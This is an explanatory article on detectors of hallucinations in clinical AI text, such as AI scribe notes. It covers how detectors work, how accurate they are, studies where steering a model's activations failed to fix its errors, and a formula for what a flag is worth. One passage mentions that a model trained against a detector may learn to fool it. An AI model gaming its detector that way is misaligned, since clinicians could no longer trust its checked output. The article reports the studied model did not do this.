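# What a hallucination detector is worth when it cannot fix the output

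## What a hallucination detector does and what it leaves undone

A hallucination detector is software that estimates whether a statement written by an AI model is a hallucination, meaning that it is false or that the model's source material does not support it. When the estimated risk is high enough, the detector flags the statement with a warning. Some products also propose a repair, but a flag-only detector leaves the text unchanged. The difference matters in medicine, where a missed error can harm a patient and every false flag (a warning on a correct statement) takes up a clinician's time.

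An AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, might write "amiodarone" for a patient who takes amlodipine. Amlodipine is a common blood pressure drug, while amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms and interacts with many other medicines. The patient has never taken amiodarone, and a detector marks the sentence that mentions it.

The patient in this example is invented, but real scribes make this type of mistake. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations in the scribe's output, including medications and drug allergies that nobody had discussed. Cardiologists writing about their own Dutch-language scribe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* found that it had changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg"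 (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol to a remark that the patient was having no fun. Those errors are easy to spot, but amiodarone in place of amlodipine is not.

Marking the sentence does nothing for the patient by itself. Several more things have to happen:

1. Someone sees the flag, which means opening the draft in a view that shows it, before signing.
2. That person believes the flag, and does not dismiss it as one more oversensitive warning.
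3. They find out the truth. The flag sits on the word "amiodarone", and "amlodipine" appears nowhere. The doctor has to remember it, ask the patient or look at the pharmacy record.
4. They change the note. Deleting the sentence removes the false drug but leaves the true one missing. If the software has already copied amiodarone into a medication list or a referral letter, those need changing too.
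5. They do it in time, before another doctor reads the note and, say, cuts the dose of a medicine that interacts with amiodarone.

Walker, who co-founded the medical-calculator company MDCalc, asks of clinical AI in *The Trust Layer*, an essay for the company, "if this is wrong, who knows, and who fixes it?" A detector that only flags errors helps with "who knows", and only when the doctor would otherwise have missed the error. That may be common. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points to a growing body of research in which physicians frequently fail to recognise errors in AI-generated medical information.

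Research on medical warnings covers both machine errors and human errors, which are easy to confuse. In the amiodarone case, an AI made the mistake and software checked it. Many studies instead concern software that checks clinicians, such as a program that warns a doctor who prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. The steps from flag to benefit are the same, but the person receiving the flag is in a different position. Doctors warned about their own prescription had a reason for writing it and may have information the software lacks, whereas doctors reading a scribe's draft have no stake in the sentence but may never have thought about it. A response rate from one setting is therefore only a rough guide to the other.

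AI errors and clinician errors also overlap in practice. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of medication errors by OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions. One of the errors was a dangerously high dose, which would become a clinician's error once a doctor ordered it.

### How detectors work

One family of detectors asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in *Nature* in 2024. The program samples, say, ten answers and groups them by meaning, so that "twice a day" and "every twelve hours" go in the same group. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the score is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The score is 0 if all ten answers have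 the same meaning, and about 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two. The method is good at catching guesses because they tend to vary between samples. It misses errors that the model repeats consistently, including falsehoods it learned firmly in training. The right answer may be among the samples, but the method doesn't identify it.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to each word. Developers collect outputs that people have labelled right or wrong, record the activations $h$ behind each one, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for wrong outputs and near 0 for correct ones. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, but they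 require access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial system usually lacks. They also give the reader less information than any other kind of detector, since they produce only a number, without a reason for the flag or an alternative answer. Even a good probe doesn't guarantee a way to repair the output, because attempts to push the same activations towards a correct answer, known as steering, can fail.

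Checking claims against a source is closer to what a careful human reviewer does. The software splits the text into single claims, searches the patient's record or the medical literature for relevant passages, and flags the claims that those passages contradict or fail to support. Here the search often finds the correct answer too. If the pharmacy record lists amlodipine, the detector can display that line beside the draft. But when the search finds nothing, the flag means only that the places searched contain no support for the claim, and the doctor still has to work out whether the claim is false or the record is incomplete. A record last updated yesterday, for example, won't include a drug that the patient first mentioned this morning.

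Looking up facts also does little to guard against bad reasoning from true facts, and that gap may be large. A literature review by Heydari and Alavi (2026), *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, summarises a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

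Developers can also have a second language model judge the text. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation framework from the Abu Dhabi company M42, used a "cross-examination" method to measure hallucination in clinical text without a reference text. More recently, *UW researchers build AI 'judge' to grade AI-written patient summaries*, from the UW–Madison School of Medicine and Public Health, announced a grader for summaries. A second model can explain its verdict and propose a replacement sentence, but the replacement is also AI output and may be wrong.

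Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a blunt version of this objection, that clinicians who use AI to check AI end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". This seems right when the two models share training data and therefore miss the same errors. It seems much less right when the second model works from the patient's record and the first model failed to use it.

### Measuring a detector's accuracy

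Suppose a detector checks 1,000 sentences, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Sentence is wrong | Sentence is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No flag | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of outputs that contain an error, is 20 in 1,000 here, or 2%. Sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that get flagged, is 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity, the share of correct outputs that don't get flagged, is 931 of 980, or 95%. Even at these rates, the positive predictive value, the share of flags that point to a real error, is only 16 of 65, or about 25%, so a doctor who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong about three times out of four.

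If the same detector checks worse text, with 120 wrong sentences in the 1,000, it raises 96 true flags and 44 false ones. Its positive predictive value rises to 69%, though the detector itself hasn't changed. So a vendor's figure for positive predictive value means little without the prevalence of wrong sentences in the text it was measured on.

Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs the detector picks a threshold above which an output is flagged. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because the AUROC compares one wrong output with one correct output, it doesn't reflect how rare errors are. When errors are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false flags.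 The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether outputs given a 30% risk of error are wrong 30% of the time.

### How often clinical AI text is wrong

Much depends on prevalence, but published figures range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation.

The bottom of that range matches the rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a study by the London company Tortus AI (Asgari, Montaña-Brown, Dubois and colleagues, 2025). According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-generated notes from 18 experimental configurations. They judged 1.47% to be hallucinated, roughly 190 sentences, and considered 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. This rate is per sentence, and a whole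 note is more likely to contain an error. If errors fell independently, a note of 30 sentences would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in bad notes, so the real chance would be lower. Other studies grade whole notes. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, 6 of 68 orthopaedic notes (8.8%) scored 3 or less out of 5 because of critical inaccuracies. In most of those six, the AI had inserted stray background words or fragments of conversation into key parts of the note.

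A more recent figure comes from seven hospitals that use a chart-summarising tool from the records company Epic. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), researchers built a detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 single claims and flagged 11.79% of them. On average, that is about seven flags per summary of about sixty claims.

Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight of the facts was fabricated, but the evidence shows only that the detector flagged that many as possible errors. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims, but the validation set had only 295 claims from five summaries, so that figure rests on nine disagreements. If the same 3% disagreement rate held across all the summaries and every disagreement were a false flag, about a quarter of the flags would be false and the true error rate would be near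 9%. If every disagreement were instead a missed error, the true rate would be near 15%. The physicians' agreement is still decent evidence that a model working from the record can check another model's text.

Hallucination rates also vary a lot with the model and the task. Small fine-tuned models summarising stroke procedures hallucinated at rates of 23–25% in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, the mean rate for advice on emergency stroke treatment fell from 33.6% with a single model to 20.6% with several working together, which still leaves many hallucinations to catch.

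The strongest current models do far better on average. Cortico Health, which runs a public leaderboard for diagnostic safety, found that Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of 640 serious cases, while Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B missed 316. A missed diagnosis is not quite a hallucination, but these results show how widely error rates vary between models. A low average can also hide a high error rate on a particular disease. GPT-6 Astra missed only 14 of the 640 serious cases, about 2%, yet it missed 11 of 25 cases of pancreatic cancer.

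Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. Heydari and Alavi found no consensus on the definition, and only 5 of the 21 sources in their review were empirical. Errors also vary in severity. The outpatient scribe that invented drug allergies also invented smoking status and living arrangements, and a raw error count weights these equally. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. These ratings are more useful than a count, but they take time, and the physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes.

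Clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, more than double the rate of hallucinations, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also describes omissions as the most common error in studies of AI scribes. Epic's tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. A detector that scores sentences cannot score missing ones, so even if it caught every hallucination, it would miss this larger group of errors.

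### A checking layer on the market

Companies have started to sell checking as a separate product. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports research in which the clinical AI company Doximity found that its own dose-verification tool outperformed general-use models, a result the company had an obvious interest in.

MDCalc launched CrossCover in November 2026. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as software that sits between clinicians and the AI applications they use. It removes identifying patient data from outgoing questions, and its CrossCheck feature compares the applications' answers with established medical evidence.

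That makes CrossCheck a source-checking detector, with the literature as its source. This approach suits errors in medical knowledge and in the use of clinical rules. On MDCalc's blog, its chief executive Joe Habboushe describes a trainee who says that a 65-year-old with a head injury needs no scan under the Canadian CT Head Rule. The rule classes patients aged 65 or over as high risk, so anyone who checks the answer against it finds the correction as well as the error. Checking the medical literature can't show that the amiodarone note is wrong, because amiodarone is a real drug with real uses. To find out that this patient takes something else, someone would have to check with the patient, the record or the recording of the visit.

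Yesil also says that an external filter adds a step to the clinician's work and can be no better than the databases it relies on, but gives no sensitivity or positive predictive value for CrossCheck. Walker's own essay criticizes tools that are called "validated" on the basis of a study by the developer, or of 17 patients. A hospital considering CrossCheck could reasonably hold MDCalc to the same standard.

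## Checking whether a detected error can be corrected automatically

If software can repair an error, merely flagging it is a poor substitute. It therefore makes sense to check whether the software can make the repair before working out what a flag is worth. Two studies from 2026 suggest that sometimes it can't, at least by steering, which means altering the model's activations. In both studies, a probe could detect some information about a model's medical mistakes in its activations, but steering mostly failed to correct them.

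### Four attempts to steer a triage model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models on triage, the sorting of patients who need urgent attention from those who don't. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled every case.

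Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B named 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Yet a probe on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers tried four ways of getting that information into the answer.

The first used the other model, Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 that an operator can overwrite. The researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most closely tied to each type of hazard. Oddly, switching those concepts off worked best among the simple settings, and overwriting random concepts worked about as well. The researchers think the layer hardly affects the output. Since 99.92% of the strengths were below 0.01, the model probably carries the information by other routes.

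For the second method, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. In Qwen's middle layer, 3,695 of these features were associated with hazards. Holding the top 20 at the level typical of hazards Qwen had detected changed no verdicts, and neither did holding random features. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A simpler explanation is that the autoencoder was poor. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens (words or parts of words) and left an average of 1,455 features active at once, which is not very sparse.

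The third method, activation patching, takes Qwen's average activations for hazards it caught and subtracts the average for hazards it missed. The program adds a multiple of the resulting direction to one layer while the model writes. To choose the layer, the team used a "logit lens", which converts each layer's activations into a provisional ranking of next words. Words such as "ambulance" never came near the top at any layer. The team concluded that the hazard signal is spread over many dimensions and that a single direction captures only part of it.

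They give much the same reason for the limits of the fourth method, a "truthfulness separator vector". This vector is also the average for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones, but taken one layer later. The two methods are nearly the same, and the better result came from steering more strongly.

| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts tied to hazards, switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
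| Random concepts, switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last row shows a real gain of 15 cases, though 60 hazards were still missed. The team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction spoiled six more cases than it repaired, so the vector probably does carry useful information. The comparison covers only hazard cases, and a push towards "this is urgent" could also raise false alarms among the 256 benign ones.

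### How much of the gap is real

Basu and colleagues' main result is a 53-point gap between what the model represents internally and what it writes. There are three reasons to think the gap is smaller than that.

The first problem is how the team scored the answers. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a listed phrase, such as "call your doctor" or "urgent care". But the models were often addressing a care coordinator, so they wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. A looser reading raises Qwen's sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, or 105 of the 144 hazards. So about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were not missed, and some of the 19 repairs may have changed only the wording. The paper points out that the strict reading applied equally to steered and unsteered answers, but that doesn't rule out a change in wording alone.

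The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity (45.1%) from an AUROC (98.2%), which are different quantities. A fairer comparison, using the paper's own figures, is that the probe classified about 96% of cases correctly and Qwen's answers 70%, a gap of 26 points.

The third is the mix of cases. Hazards made up 66% of the physician-written cases and 6% of the real messages, so anyone who can tell the two sources apart already knows a lot. Suppose a "detector" gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. It ranks a hazard above a benign case whenever the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real, and ties count as half:

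$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256}+\frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right)\approx 0.673+0.152\approx 0.83$$

That is an AUROC of 0.83 without any medicine. The source alone also classifies 320 of the 400 cases correctly, which beats Qwen's 281.

The obvious check is to report the probe's AUROC separately for each source, but the paper gives it only for all 400 cases together. The paper does separate the results by source for Qwen's answers, which named 47% of the hazards in the physician-written cases and 3 of the 12 in the real messages.

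The overall AUROC of 0.982 sets a lower bound on how well the probe does within each group. The 144 hazards and 256 benign cases form 36,864 pairs, and the probe ranked the benign case above the hazard in about 660 of them. Even if all 660 errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases were physician-written, the AUROC within that group would be about 0.93, so the probe does detect hazards there. For the real messages, which are what a clinic would run the probe on, the same worst case gives only 0.71, and with 12 hazards any estimate would be shaky.

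An easier repair needs no steering. If the probe flags a hazard and the model's answer mentions none, the software can add a line saying that the case may be urgent. Basu and colleagues propose something close to this, with a person reviewing the flagged cases. That person would still have to work out what the hazard is, because the probe gives only a yes or no.

### Steering on exam questions

Knowing that one answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong still leaves several others to choose from. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this harder case on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The main model was Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B.

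Liu focused on errors that looked fixable, which the paper calls "overthinking". In these cases, the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but goes wrong in a particular long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with only 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other".

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the layer, the strength, the number of directions and the method for finding them. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4, and steering along a direction common to all types of error lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering was strong enough to change 38–56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined in full, but it made at least as many answers wrong as it corrected.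 The code worked, since the same program raised refusals of borderline requests from 4 in 50 to 9 in 50 when it steered along a direction for refusal.

Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, corrected 133 answers but made 208 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 68.9% to 63.0%. Liu had more success with a crude method, sampling ten answers to each question and taking the most common one, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%.

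Liu also used the activations for abstention, which means withholding answers that are too likely to be wrong. This used a separate probe, trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, although the abstract describes it as the same one. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, which is poor, but better than the five other single-run measures of uncertainty that Liu compared. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the safest probe scores, its accuracy was 72.3%, up 5.5 points.

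For every 1,000 questions, that rule withholds 400 answers, about 166 of them wrong and 234 right. This halves the number of wrong answers that reach the reader. The majority vote reached about the same accuracy while answering every question, but it used ten times as much computation. So for this model and these questions, repairing errors worked better than flagging them, although steering was the wrong way to repair them.

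### Why a readable signal may not be a usable control

An activation can vary with an error without causing it. A probe will still use that activation, because a probe only has to predict the error. Changing the activation won't correct the error, just as moving the needle on a fuel gauge doesn't fill the tank.

Even when the activations affect the answer, the best direction for detecting false statements usually differs from the best direction for steering. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the activations within each group. In the standard textbook case, the best probe is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. This probe gives little weight to noisy dimensions, but there is no reason to avoid them when steering.

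Suppose the two groups differ by 4 in a noisy dimension with a variance of 16, and by 1 in a quiet dimension with a variance of 0.25. The probe's weights are then 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4. The probe gives the quiet dimension 16 times as much weight, although most of the difference between the groups lies in the noisy one. The probe's direction is about 72° away from the direction that leads from one group to the other, so a push along it is mostly sideways to the intended correction.

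*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing and steering directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but steering with it moved the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as steering with $\Delta\mu$ did, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text.

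That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's tests included average-difference directions too. Liu's explanation is entanglement. About 88% of the overthinking direction overlapped with a general direction for correct versus incorrect answers. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions didn't lower it on average. The model seems to use the same direction to reason, so a push that helps one answer harms another. A small trained network, which can adjust the push for each case, did better than any fixed direction. It corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, a gain of 2.8 points.

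Steering has a better record with behaviour that is either on or off. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that in Gemma 2 2B one direction both detected and removed unwanted formatting marks around computer-readable output in every test. Fabrication was harder to control. A probe perfectly separated questions about real places and people from questions about made-up ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", but pushing along a direction taken from the same activations made the model fabricate more. A direction blended from detection and refusal got the model to decline 73% of the obviously fake questions and 60% of the plausible fakes. Declining is the correct answer to a question about an invented country, but not when a scribe has got a real patient's drug wrong.

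All of these models are small, and larger ones might respond differently. The best evidence on size comes from *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), which includes Llama 3.1 70B, a model nine times their size. Probes could detect both whether that model needed an outside tool for a question and whether it would use one, and by the last layer the two directions were almost at right angles, as in the smaller models. Steering might still work there, since Galeone and colleagues found that the angle doesn't predict how well steering works. Even if it did work, hospitals that rent a commercial model usually couldn't steer it.

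### What does repair errors

**Resampling** works when the model usually answers the question correctly. Liu's majority vote corrected every overthinking error, but only because the definition of overthinking guarantees it. It corrected just 18.6% of the other errors.

A detector can reduce the computation needed for resampling by selecting which answers to resample. CHECK, a detection system that Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, scored GPT-4o's answers to MedQA by their risk of hallucination. It then reran the riskiest 40% twelve times each and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%, which is about 15 more correct answers on a test of this size. The paper's abstract attributes a 5-point gain to CHECK, but most of that gain came from having GPT-4o reason step by step, before the detector was used.

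How the second attempt starts also matters. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used a probe to trigger repairs in chains of arithmetic. Prompting the model again corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Branching into several continuations and picking one did better. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four answers and made none wrong, though four is a very small number.

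**Retrieval** gives the model the facts before it writes, and it produced CHECK's most striking result. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. Their checker marked 31% of the answers as hallucinations when the model saw only a trial's title, 3.6% when it saw the full registry record, and 0.3% when it saw a prepared summary. The rate fell because the model had better material, not because a program flagged and repaired its answers. The checker judged answers against the same database of summaries, so the 0.3% partly measures faithful copying. The drop from 31% to 3.6% is still a strong argument for trying retrieval first. CHECK's design also allows for rewriting a flagged answer with verified facts in view, but these figures don't measure that step.

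Blocking removes a false statement before it can do harm. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. The agents, built on Meta's Llama 4, often invented a patient's reply or a test result, and a second pass by the same model filtered their statements. In the most customised version, the filter blocked 367 of 461 false statements in one set of cases and 447 of 525 in another. False statements still got through in about a third of the cases.

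The paper reports that safeguards dealt with 89.9% of hallucinations, including those prevented by better prompts. The filter's own share was about 83%. The version with these safeguards used more than ten times as many tokens as Llama 4 alone, and its diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between cases where a false statement got through and cases where none did. The paper suggests that the hallucinations may have led the agents to gather more information. Blocking an invented potassium level doesn't supply the real one, but an agent that can still order the test has a way to get it.

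The most ambitious approach is to train the model on the detector's signal. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the program prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. A second pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections, and training rewards those that score well. In use, the program generates 32 candidate repairs and picks the best.

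The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from repairing claims it had already made. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs into the text as the model wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the text. The same monitoring and in-text repairs reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by about 31%, so roughly half of the effect needed no training.

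Of every 100 hallucinations, the probes caught 56. The model correctly fixed only about 12 of those, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24. The test questions covered general subjects such as biology, law and history, so the rates for clinical notes could be quite different.

Scoring with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large model with web search. A known risk of training a model against a detector is that the model learns to fool it. The team took its scores from a frozen copy of the original model and found that the trained model learned to make better repairs instead. *HARPO* (2026) and *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describe other training methods that use a detector's output as a reward or penalty.

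### Telling an uncorrectable error from a costly one

Whether an error can be corrected depends on where the right answer can be found. To check this, a hospital could collect a sample of flagged errors, have someone determine the correct answer for each, and try the possible repairs, starting with the cheapest.

If the output has only two possible values, flagging one implies that the other is correct. Otherwise, the next thing to try is sampling more answers. Sadeghi and Becker collected one standard answer and five samples for each of 4,000 trivia questions. They separated errors with a correct answer among the six from errors without one, and split most of the latter by how consistently the model repeated the same wrong answer. Errors without a correct answer among the six were at least six times as common as errors with one. Steering the models towards "I don't know" turned 18–44% more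 of the inconsistent errors into abstentions, but only 2–5% more of the consistent ones. It rarely produced a correct answer, even when the six included one.

This test can miss correctable errors because six attempts are few. If the model gives the right answer 15% of the time, all five samples will miss it 44% of the time. The test can also make errors on multiple-choice questions look correctable when a sample is right by chance. Liu reports that at least one of ten samples was right for 94.2% of questions, but ten blind guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time with four options and 89% with five. A correct answer among the samples is useful only if something can pick it out, and majority voting picked the right answer for 72.7% of questions.

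If sampling fails to correct the error, the hospital can rerun the case with the sources attached, such as the pharmacy record, the guideline or the recording of the visit. If the error then disappears, it was correctable and occurred because the software wasn't connected to the record.

At each stage the hospital also has to count the correct outputs that the repair spoils. Suppose a repair fixes a share $c$ of wrong outputs and spoils a share $d$ of correct ones, and that both kinds of change matter equally. If a share $p$ of the outputs is wrong, the repair helps only when $pc > (1-p)d$. Basu and colleagues' best method had $c = 0.24$ and $d = 0.06$, so it would do net harm wherever fewer than about 20% of outputs were wrong, which is the case for most clinical text. Repairing only flagged outputs helps, but if 25% of them are wrong, repairing 100 would fix about six and spoil about five.

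The software cannot correct the remaining errors with the sources it has. If none of those sources mentions amlodipine, someone has to ask the patient.

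## Calculating what a flag is worth

A flag on an error that the software can't repair only provides information. In decision theory, information has value only if it can change what somebody does. According to Washburn's essay on military planning, *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, this requires someone who is uncertain about a decision and has the power to act on the answer.

The value of information is the difference between the best result one can expect with it and without it. In one of Washburn's examples, planners of an air attack can expect a score of 119.4 without a weather forecast and 139.7 with one, so the forecast is worth 20.3 points. It would be worth nothing if they had to fly the same plan in any weather. The amount of uncertainty removed does not measure this value. Washburn imagines a commander who is 90% sure that a tank belongs to the enemy. Learning whose tank it is would remove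 0.469 bits of uncertainty, while learning whether its serial number is odd or even would remove a full bit but be useless.

In theory, the expected value of free information is never negative, because an ideal decision maker can ignore it. A hallucination detector can still have a negative value, because checking its flags takes time and readers may check the text less carefully after the detector has scanned it. A formula for its value therefore has to include how people behave.

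### Building the formula

An output, such as a draft note, contains an error with probability $p$. An uncorrected error does harm $H$ on average. Without a detector, the reader finds and repairs a share $u$ of errors, called the unaided catch rate, which prevents an average harm of $pHu$ per output.

The detector flags an error with probability $Se$, its sensitivity, and someone then repairs the error with probability $c$, the correction rate. If the detector misses the error, the reader repairs it with probability $u'$. The gain over having no detector is $pH[Se\cdot c+(1-Se)u'-u]$. The formula subtracts $u$, the repair rate without a detector, because people would have found some of the errors they repair after a flag even without it.

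Every flag also costs something to handle, $r$, whether it is true or false. If $Sp$ is the specificity, the share of outputs with a flag is $p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp)$. Finally, a reader may respond to a false flag by changing a statement that was correct. This happens with probability $w$ and does harm $D$. Putting these together gives the value per output:

$$V=pH[Se\cdot c+(1-Se)u'-u]-r[p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp)]-wD(1-p)(1-Sp)$$

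The formula leaves out the licence fee and installation cost, which a buyer has to subtract. It also uses the same $H$ for every error. If a detector mostly catches misspellings and misses wrong drugs, the formula will overstate its value unless the buyer calculates each type of error separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it raises 40 true flags and 95 false ones. Readers catch 30% of errors without a detector. With the detector running, they catch 20% of the errors it misses.

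| | No detector | Detector, $c=0.6$ | Detector, $c=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs after a flag | 0 | 24 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Repairs without a flag | 15 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total repairs | 15 | 26 | 12 |
| Flags to handle | 0 | 135 | 135 |

At a correction rate of 0.6, the clinic gains 11 repairs for 135 flags, or about 12 flags per extra repair. This ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on $H$, which is hard to estimate. A clinic can decide whether checking 12 flags is worth one more fixed error.

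At a correction rate of 0.25, the detector finds 80% of the errors and the notes end up worse than before. The break-even point, ignoring handling costs and spoiled statements, is where $40c+2=15$, so $c=0.325$. In general it is

$$c^*=\frac{u-(1-Se)u'}{Se}$$

If the detector doesn't change how often people catch unflagged errors, so that $u'=u$, this reduces to $c^*=u$ at any sensitivity. Flagging then helps only if people repair flagged errors more often than they would have repaired errors unaided.

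The correction rate could fall below the unaided catch rate, even though a reader who ignores a flag can still notice the error. Readers might rely on the detector to do the checking and then dismiss its flags, or the flags might appear in a view that nobody opens. Readers may also delete the wrong drug without adding the right one, which doesn't count as a correct repair.

The fall from $u=0.3$ to $u'=0.2$ may mean that the errors without flags are harder to spot, rather than that readers have become careless. If readers are as careful as before, they would have caught 2 of those 10 errors without the detector, and therefore 13 of the 40 that it flags. That is 32.5%, the same as the break-even rate. The calculation holds under both explanations, but only carelessness would be a harm that the detector caused.

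### Which inputs matter most

To compare repairs with handling time, we need a common unit. Suppose that each flag takes one minute to handle and that an average uncorrected error does as much harm as losing 60 minutes of a clinician's time. The 60 is invented, and a clinic should replace it with its own estimate. With $c=0.6$ and no spoiled statements, the detector is worth $11\times60-135=525$ minutes per 1,000 drafts. Including handling time raises the break-even correction rate from 0.325 to about 0.38.

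The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Value per 1,000 drafts, in minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| False flags that spoil a correct statement, 0 to 10% (with $D=H$) | −45 | −570 |
| Prevalence, 5% to 1% | 25 | −500 |
| Unaided catch rate, 0.3 to 0.4 | 225 | −300 |
| Correction rate, 0.6 to 0.7 | 765 | +240 |
| Sensitivity, 0.8 to 0.9 | 640 | +115 |
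| Specificity, 0.9 to 1.0 | 620 | +95 |
| Catch rate for unflagged errors, 0.2 to 0.3 | 585 | +60 |

Sensitivity and specificity, the two numbers that vendors advertise, rank near the bottom. The unaided catch rate matters more, and a clinic can't learn it from the vendor because it depends on the clinic's own readers. The top row is the most worrying because the detector's whole benefit disappears if a doctor deletes a correct statement after one false flag in ten and each deletion does as much harm as leaving an error in place.

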